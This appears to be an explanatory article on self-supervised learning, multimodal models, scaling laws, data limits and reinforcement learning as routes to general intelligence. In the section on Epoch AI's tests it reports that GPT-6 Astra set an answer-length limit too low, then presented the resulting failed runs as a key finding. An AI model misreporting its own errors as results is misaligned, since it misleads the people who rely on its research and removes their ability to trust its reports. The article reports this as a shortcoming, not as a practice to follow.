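# Self-supervised learning and multimodal models as routes to general intelligence

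## What are self-supervised learning and multimodal models?

Self-supervised learning trains an AI model on data that nobody has labelled. A training program hides part of each example, the model predicts the hidden part from the rest, and the hidden part then serves as the right answer. A multimodal model learns from more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, video, sound or recorded robot movements. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin their training with self-supervised learning on text, and the best-known chatbots now also accept pictures and speech. Some researchers think that one or both of these methods, on a large enough scale, lead to general intelligence in machines, while others think that something essential is missing.

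### Where the training signal comes from

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It can learn in quite different ways from a short video of a cup sliding off a table, with the caption "a cup falls and breaks on the kitchen floor".

In supervised learning, a person watches the clip and attaches a label, such as "breaks". The network guesses the label, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to bring its next guess closer. In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error. It might steer a robot hand that grabs for the cup, with a reward of 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, and training makes the rewarded movements more likely. A recording is little use in the plain form of this method, because the hand needs a real or simulated cup to reach for. In self-supervised learning, the program hides part of the data,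 such as the second half of the clip or the word "floor" in the caption, and the network predicts it from the rest. Nobody has to label what happened to the cup, because the recording shows it.

Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an essay by Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, describes the method in general terms as predicting any hidden part or property of the input from any visible part. LeCun and Misra object to the older name, "unsupervised learning", because a self-supervised model gets far more feedback than a supervised one. Older papers use that name, often for methods now called self-supervised.

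In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton measure in bits how much more feedback self-supervised learning provides than labels or rewards. A label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits on average, so a label from a list of a thousand categories conveys at most about ten. A reward also conveys only a few. A single uncompressed colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 1.2 million bits. This comparison overstates video's advantage, because most of those bits record lighting, camera grain and whatever has not changed since the previous frame, and it is unclear how many of the rest teach a network anything about objects such as cups.

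### What the model predicts

A model reads and predicts data in units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word; in an image, it can be a small square patch. The network turns each token into a representation (also called an embedding), a list of numbers that encodes it. Similar things get similar lists. Bengio and his co-authors see this as the main advantage of the approach, because if "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have nearly the same representation, much of what the network learns about one day carries over to the other without further training.

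Today's language models are trained to predict the next token. Given "the cup fell on the", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training reduces the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. For next-token prediction, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that token is "floor" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The same method works on video once a program has turned the frames into tokens. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) cites GAIA-1, a world model that treats driving as a sequence of tokens to continue. A world model predicts how a situation will change, often given an action.

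A related family of objectives trains the network to restore masked or corrupted input. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained a network to recover them from the words on both sides. Without masking, a network that used both sides would let each word indirectly "see itself" through the layers, and the prediction would be trivial. With images, a program can remove patches or colour, or add noise. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), systems such as DIAMOND predict the next observation by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise.

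Filling gaps is harder in pictures than in text. LeCun and Misra point out that when a missing word might be "lion" or "cheetah", the network can score every word in the vocabulary. It cannot do the same for a picture of a breaking cup, because it cannot list every way the pieces might scatter.

The remaining family of methods avoids the difficulty by reconstructing nothing. The program makes two views of the same thing, such as two crops of one frame with the colours altered, and trains the network to give them similar representations. The network could match all views perfectly by giving every input the same representation, a failure called collapse. Contrastive methods prevent this by also pushing apart the representations of different images, while other methods prevent it without these negative examples. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023)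 sorts the modern methods for images into four groups, three of which are variants of view matching that prevent collapse in different ways. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun favours, combines gap-filling with matching by predicting the representation of the missing part rather than its pixels.

### From prediction to use

Developers train a network to guess blanked-out words mainly for what else it can do afterwards, so they train it in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, is usually self-supervised and uses broad data. Post-training covers the later steps that shape the model, such as reinforcement learning or training on examples of good answers.

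*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, published by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues in June 2018, introduced the first GPT model and trained it in two stages. They first pretrained a network to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then added one output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples of each task, which is called fine-tuning. Three passes through the labelled data were enough for most tasks, and the model beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks, including results from systems designed specifically for the task.

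Transfer is an improvement on one task that comes from training on another. The GPT experiments measured it by copying over different numbers of layers from the pretrained network. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, each additional layer helped, and transferring all of them gave gains of up to 9%. So the network had learned something useful for the test from the books at every layer, beyond the meanings of single words.

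Researchers can also test what a model learned in pretraining with a probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen model's representations. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) pretrained a network by matching views of images, then trained a linear classifier on its representations. The classifier reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which matched a standard network trained with labels from the start. The probe still needs labels. A good score means that the information is present in the representations and easy to extract, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information in other tasks.

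Post-training began as a light finishing step, but it has grown. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international scientific assessment published in February 2026, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from this later stage. This makes it harder to credit a current model's abilities to self-supervision.

### Several kinds of data

A model is multimodal if it can relate information from one modality to information from another. Developers either train one model on several modalities from the start (native multimodal pretraining) or train a vision or audio model and a language model separately and then join them (late fusion).

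One modality can supply the training targets for another. Balestriero and his co-authors mention a 2016 method that removed the audio track from videos and had the network predict the missing sound, which in the clip of the cup would be the crash. No person had to match the sound to the images, because the camera recorded them together.

It is less clear whether learning from captions counts as self-supervised. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match captions to pictures from 400 million pairs collected on the internet. They noted that four earlier papers had used text paired with images in a similar way, but had described their methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively.

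All four descriptions are partly right. The people who wrote the captions were not labelling data for a machine, so the pictures already had text that could be used for training. But a caption reflects a human judgement about what matters in a scene. The one on the cup video mentions the cup and the floor but not the wallpaper, while a network working from pixels has to discover for itself that the wallpaper doesn't matter. Good captions also take work to collect. In one existing collection of 100 million photographs, many of the titles were automatic file names, and only about 15 million pictures were left after filtering for titles or descriptions in English. The CLIP team gathered its own data with a list of 500,000 search queries. Success with captions is therefore clearer evidence for multimodal training than for self-supervision.

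### A short history

For a long time, neural networks with many layers did not work well. According to *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2006), they were generally no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse, but few people had reported this because it was a negative result. The same year, Hinton, Osindero and Teh showed in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* how to train a deep network one layer at a time without labels. In a common version of the idea, the first layer learns to reconstruct the input, the second learns to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on. Labels are used only afterwards, to fine-tune the whole network. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, reported that the best results on supervised tasks usually involved unsupervised pre-training of this kind.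 Their simulations suggested that it steers the network towards solutions that work better on new data.

Pre-training without labels then went out of fashion, at least for images. Simpler units made deep networks easy to train directly. In 2012 a network trained on more than a million labelled photographs almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, and training on labelled data looked like the way forward.

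Work on language revived self-supervised learning. GPT-1 appeared in June 2018 and Google's BERT in October. BERT's largest version had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers) and learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. It set records on eleven language tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language tests then in wide use, it scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. These scores are now only of historical interest, but models are still pretrained on raw text and then adapted.

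Similar methods for images followed about two years later. Chen and colleagues published their contrastive network in February 2020. In early 2021, CLIP matched the accuracy of an early standard network on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. A comparable attempt in 2017 had reached 11.5% accuracy. At about the same time as CLIP, Meta pretrained a network called SEER on a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures, and it reached 84.2% on ImageNet after fine-tuning with labels.

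By 2026, researchers had applied prediction to most kinds of data that a computer can store. *Orca* (2026) sorts current systems into those that predict the next token, those that predict the next frame to generate video, and those that predict the next action to control robots. Its model, also called Orca, predicts representations of future frames.

### Three things "general intelligence" can mean

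Arguments about whether these methods lead to general intelligence are often confused because people have different abilities in mind. At least three abilities are worth distinguishing.

One is breadth, the number of tasks that a single system can do. It is the easiest to measure, and much of the evidence so far is about breadth. GPT-1 was tested on twelve language tasks, and CLIP on more than thirty image datasets.

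Another is learning efficiency, or how little practice a system needs to pick up something new. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on it. LeCun and Misra note that children can recognise any cow after seeing a few drawings of cows, and that adults learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving systems in 2021 had trained on thousands of hours of data from human drivers and still fell short.

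The last is competence in the physical world, which means knowing that a hidden object still exists, that an unsupported cup will fall, and roughly where to put a hand to catch it. The February 2026 assessment found that general-purpose models that excelled in complex contexts could still fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A cat can judge a jump very well but cannot summarise a contract. A network trained on a billion pictures may be broad because its training covered nearly everything, which doesn't show how fast it would learn something new. Evidence for one kind of generality is therefore weak evidence for the others, yet a fair amount of the literature moves from one kind to another without making the change explicit.

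### The two claims

One claim is about self-supervision. Its strong form is that prediction is enough to produce general intelligence, given a large enough model and enough data and computation. Supporters point to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how the loss falls as these quantities grow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's March 2023 interview with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, was titled "why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence", and research papers such as *ECHO* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, still cite it.

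A weaker form of the claim is that self-supervision is the main ingredient and other methods supply the rest. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) comes close to this view. It argues that predicting the next token over diverse enough data may implicitly teach a model about actions and their effects, but that explicit training on records of interaction can improve those predictions further. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adds that the amount of data for a world model should be measured by how many situations, viewpoints, bodies and rare events it covers, not just by how many tokens it contains. LeCun and Misra made a more modest claim, calling self-supervision "one step on the path to human-level intelligence", with many more to come.

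The other claim is about modalities, and it also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that a system needs more than text. *Orca* argues that the essential next step towards general intelligence is a model that continuously absorbs several kinds of signals and tracks the state of the world behind them. This argument is the paper's motivation for building the model, not yet a result. The weak form is that other modalities help. Researchers can test this fairly directly by training comparable models with and without images and checking whether the images improve anything besides the handling of images.

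Neither claim depends on the other. If a model trained only to predict text were generally intelligent in all three senses, the strong claim about self-supervision would be right, but the strong claim about modalities would be wrong.

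## Why might predicting unlabelled data produce general abilities?

The usual argument for why next-word prediction might produce general abilities starts with the process that produced the data. A model that captures this process will predict the data better than one that has only memorised common phrases. A large collection of text records people doing many different things, so a network that keeps getting better at predicting all of it should pick up many of the skills those people used, although nobody set them as tasks.

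Predicting unlabelled data might produce general abilities because, past a certain point, the best way to predict what comes next is to be able to do the task the data records. In chess records, for example, a model that has learned only which moves are common can predict the opening well. By move 30 the position is almost certainly new, so the model has to keep track of where the pieces are to go on predicting well. Something similar holds for predicting what follows "17 × 24 =" on a web page, the French translation after an English sentence, or the repaired code after a bug report.

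Varied text clearly contains many tasks, and GPT-1's gains on language tests after pretraining on books were an early sign that skills carry over. The weak point is the assumption that a model has to capture the process that produced the data in order to predict it well, because a simpler method might work.

### Prediction as compression

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives the argument an exact form. A good code spends few bits on likely words and many on unlikely ones, and the ideal length for a token with probability q is −log₂ q bits. If a model gives "floor" a probability of 1/8 after "the cup fell on the", the word costs 3 bits. A probability of 1/2 would bring the cost down to 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 would raise it to 10. For a text of n tokens, the expected total is the cross-entropy:

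H(p, q) = average of [−log₂ q(x₁) − log₂ q(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Here q(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gives to the second token after reading the first, and the average is over texts drawn from p, the distribution of real text. Pretraining reduces this quantity, but developers usually divide it by the number of tokens and use natural logarithms, so one bit equals 0.69 units of loss.

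Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses the probabilities to encode the text as a file. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the slice for the token that occurs, divides that slice in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. Then it stores one binary number from the final slice. The better the text is predicted, the wider the final slice and the fewer digits the number needs. The file comes within a bit or two of the ideal length for the whole text, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

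Shannon also proved that no code can average fewer bits than one with q equal to p, and any mismatch between the two raises the average. A model can reach the minimum only by assigning the same probabilities as the process that produced the text, and that process includes people who do sums and play chess. This is the best support for the argument, but it concerns only probabilities, and two quite different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities.

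Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, connect language modelling to an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It averages the predictions of every possible computer program, giving a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. On any data, its total log loss in bits exceeds that of any given program by at most that program's length. So if a short program generated the data, the ideal predictor would soon predict about as well as that program. No computer can run this predictor in full, though, and a trained neural network has no such guarantee.

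Delétang and his co-authors tested real networks by using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte of small greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech. The images shrank to 43.4% of their original size according to the paper's summary and 48.0% according to its results table, and the speech to 16.4% and 21.0%. By either set of figures, the model compressed the images more than PNG, an image format (58.5%), and the speech more than FLAC, an audio format (30.3%). Chinchilla had to infer the regularities of each 2,048-byte piece from that piece alone. Tiny networks trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images. The networks differed in both size and training data, so the comparison cannot show which mattered, but it suggests that broad training in prediction carries over to unfamiliar material.

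These figures exclude the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That makes it impractical for compressing one gigabyte, but its size seems more reasonable compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, which take up more than five terabytes at the usual four bytes per token.

People linked compression to intelligence before these models existed. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a 1999 proposal used text compression as an intelligence test, and in 2006 the Hutter Prize offered money for compressing Wikipedia. The same paper cites *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) for a correlation across current models between compression and performance on other tasks. However, better compression might be a sign of a generally better model rather than the cause of its abilities.

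### LeCun's cake

Compression explains what prediction encourages a model to learn, but not why prediction should work better than labels or rewards. Yann LeCun made the best-known argument for that. At a 2016 conference he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Synced (2019) reported that he had since replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised".

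The proportions stand for amounts of feedback, which he and his co-authors compared in bits in their Turing lecture. On slides for a later talk, LeCun (2022) gave a higher estimate for labels, up to 10,000 bits per example. A network with billions of adjustable numbers needs more information to set them than people can supply one label at a time.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes how babies learn, mostly by watching, that hidden objects still exist (in their first months) and that unsupported objects fall (at around nine months). LeCun suggests that common sense may consist of this kind of background knowledge. This is a hypothesis about people, and it supports learning from observation in general more than predicting text in particular.

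The objection about camera grain also applies to Yann LeCun's cake analogy, in which self-supervised learning is the bulk of the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Unlabelled data contains more information than labels do, but some of it is irrelevant detail, whereas a label answers a question that somebody cared about. The analogy therefore supports training on prediction first and using scarce labels and rewards later. It doesn't justify omitting reinforcement learning, which now makes up a larger share of training than the analogy suggests.

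### What scaling laws predict

If prediction teaches skills, it matters how quickly prediction improves. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The middle term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

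Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The data term in its loss is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.2849, or about 0.142. Doubling the data multiplies this term by 2^−0.2849, or about 0.82, which reduces it to about 0.117. The total loss therefore falls by about 0.025, from about 1.92, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.6% to 15.0%.

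*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later found that these values fitted the data poorly. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original optimiser had stopped too early because the code averaged the errors instead of summing them, a mistake that one of the lead authors confirmed. The published paper also added error by rounding β to 0.28, which on its own moves the answer in the worked case from 0.025 to 0.029.

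| Part of the loss at 70 billion parameters | Original fit | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited data, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Penalty for limited data, 2.8 trillion tokens | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Gain from doubling the data | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The correction did not change the practical advice from Hoffmann and colleagues, which was to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Chinchilla, trained that way, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a wide range of tests with the same amount of computation. The corrected fit gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original formula implied about 70.

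The formula also allows a rough check on the cake argument. At a loss of 1.92, a film review of 1,000 tokens provides about 2,800 bits of feedback, compared with one bit for a label of "positive" or "negative". But about 2,400 of those bits come from the floor, the part of the text that the formula treats as unpredictable. The argument still holds, because more than 300 bits remain, but the advantage over labels is much smaller.

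None of this can be used to forecast a particular ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any one skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has more or less learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by 0.002, less than a tenth of the reduction originally estimated for doubling the data. A model could get the same reduction by guessing punctuation slightly better.

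Steady progress in prediction can look like a sudden jump in ability when a task has many steps. If a problem needs ten correct steps in a row, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 90% raises the chance of solving the whole problem from 11% to 35%. Someone who knew the loss in advance would still need to know which tokens had improved, and how the task depends on them, to predict performance on the task.

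### Does good prediction require the true mechanism?

Planetary motion is a good test of the weak point, because people learned to predict it before they could explain it. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the force that produces the ellipses, and his law also explains tides and falling apples.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' positions also learns the physical laws that govern them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and encoded the positions as 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On solar systems it had not seen, its R², a score on which 1 is perfect,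 was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

The team then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics. If it had, it should adapt easily to any quantity that depends on masses, relative positions and velocities. They fine-tuned it on 100 datasets built from such quantities, with 100 examples in each. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

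They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, then used a program that searches for simple equations to find the law its predictions followed. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The test could be passed, because the search found the correct law all five times when applied to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

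In a smaller test, three commercial models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a planet's orbit and the force at 10 of its 450 points. Most of their estimates of the force at the other points were poor. This result is much weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces and the models are now well over a year old.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the original experiment's design. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token with a random starting representation, so the encoding did not show that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. When they probed the released model, they could recover a planet's coordinates from its token representations only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely would struggle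 to learn a law that depends on distance.

So they trained new networks on numerical coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions each network could use. When a network could use only the last two positions, which is all that Newton's equations need, a probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). With 100 positions, the score for force fell to about 0.9, but the probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The network with the longer memory predicted the orbit by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, and its predictions were more accurate.

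This reply shows that a transformer can represent the force law, but not that learning to predict accurately will lead it to do so. In these experiments, the transformer represented the law clearly only when its designers blocked an easier method of prediction, and the easier method gave the lower error. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a true world model. They also had to know in advance what to probe for.

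The data were also partly responsible. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of planets on one another and generated the paths from Kepler's equation, so an ellipse could predict every path their network was trained on. Kepler's laws are also correct for these paths, and they give a shorter description than Newton's. They would predict badly if the data included comets deflected by Jupiter or objects falling on Earth. A defender of the original argument can fairly reply that this is why varied data matter, though neither experiment tested that.

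The same paper reports a result that supports the defenders. It trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them to tell which colour had more pieces on the board. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without pretraining. But when networks trained this way had to reconstruct the board, they often got the board wrong and the set of legal moves right. Prediction had taught them about as much of the board as the next move required, which was less than the whole mechanism but still useful for a different task.

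### How much text is left?

Even if a model learns whatever abilities it needs to predict varied data, the supply of that data is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the stock of public human text. A later revision of the paper puts the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Removing low-quality text and allowing for some repetition leaves roughly 400 trillion usable tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, so the paper's median date for using up the stock is 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032.

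Ilya Sutskever thought the limit was closer. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). The Decoder reported that he compared data to fossil fuel, because there is only one internet. His stated reason was that computation keeps growing and the data do not, though people have often repeated the remark as an admission that prediction had failed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples.

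One response is to train on the same text again. Earlier work, summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), found that up to four passes (epochs) were almost as good as fresh data, and that the gains then fade quickly. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the fading more precisely. In their experiments, a token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. We would expect this on the compression view, since a model has little left to learn from a page it already predicts well.

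Larger models could also make fewer useful passes over a fixed collection of text, a less welcome result for their developers. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, and more computation beyond that point made the loss worse.

Better training methods can get more out of the same data. Kim and colleagues started with only 200 million tokens and, to discourage memorising, penalised large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that an ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. Both this estimate, which assumes unlimited computation, and their projection that the advantage lasts with more data are extrapolations. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which tested up to 3 billion tokens, found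 that the number of examples processed at each step also matters. All of these experiments used thousands of times less data than the training sets whose limits they are meant to address.

The other response is to have models write the text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of real and generated text. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones. Model-written textbooks alone gave clearly worse results, and mixtures that contained them showed some of the gradual loss of quality that theorists call model collapse, which occurs when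 models are trained on other models' output. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also reports good results from careful rephrasing, but warns that there is "no silver bullet" and that good results are harder to get with larger models.

Rephrasing seems to make existing text easier to learn from, but it cannot add facts that neither the original text nor the rewriting model contained. It therefore extends the supply of training text without removing the need for new data. Images and video can provide new information because they record things that nobody wrote down. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, together about three times the text of the indexed web. How much this data would help a model with tasks that don't involve images or video depends on transfer between modalities, for which researchers have begun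 to fit separate scaling laws.

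## Do today's abilities come from prediction or from reinforcement learning?

The abilities of today's best language models come from both prediction and reinforcement learning, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes in the largest models. Experiments on smaller models suggest that prediction supplies most of the individual skills. Reinforcement learning then makes a model use those skills more reliably and, under the right conditions, combine them to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

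### From GPT-3 to the models of late 2026

GPT-3, the clearest case of what next-token prediction can do alone, had broad but quite unreliable abilities. OpenAI released it in 2020 after training it to predict text, without any reinforcement learning. Users could set it a task by typing a few examples. Given three English words with their French translations, for instance, it would often translate a fourth. Its weights did not change while it did this, because it was only continuing the pattern in the prompt. It could add two-digit numbers almost without error but usually failed with five-digit ones.

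The models of late 2026 are far stronger, most visibly in mathematics. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, in launch claims quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

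Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a prototype operating system that Fable 5.2 designed at an Anthropic engineer's request, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The finished system boots on a laptop and has its own drivers, windows and login screen. The models can also operate ordinary programs through the screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

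The strongest model in one field is not always the strongest in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on a mathematics index but 164 on the matching software index, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

OpenAI has also measured how much of its own research its agents can do. They complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that the figures may also reflect changes in which tasks its staff handed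 over as the models improved. Its researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Where the models fall short

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it sets for its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none met it, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of benchmark scores.

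An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some of the failures. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failed runs as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one.

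The leading models in that round met 65% of the grading criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier criteria first, so the score doesn't measure how close they were to doing the job. On some individual tasks, however, their work is good enough to use. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

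Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgement. This would be expected if much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether readers will get the point of a chart. But the evidence is weak, because clearly defined tasks are also easier to describe in a prompt, and Epoch tested only finished models, without comparing them at different stages of training.

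### How reinforcement learning builds on a pretrained model

GPT-3's abilities came from prediction, but the achievements of 2026 came from both prediction and reinforcement learning. On its launch page, OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The other leading models were also pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning, so a proof by Claude is not evidence of what either method can achieve alone. Pretraining has also continued to improve. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, has fallen over time.

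For mathematics and code, developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. A program compares the answer with the known one, or runs tests on the code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. This method doesn't require people to show the model how to solve the problems, but it does require problems whose answers a program can check.

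GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25, before rescaling. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this training can help. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that chance falls below 0.1%. This kind of reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, which raises the question of whether it adds any ability the model didn't already have.

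### Does it add anything new?

Researchers try to answer this by giving a model trained with reinforcement learning and its base model, the version from before that training, many attempts at each problem. They compare the two on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 2% chance per attempt has about a 92% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts.

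In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt, the training has almost tripled the score. With 128, it has cut the score nearly in half.

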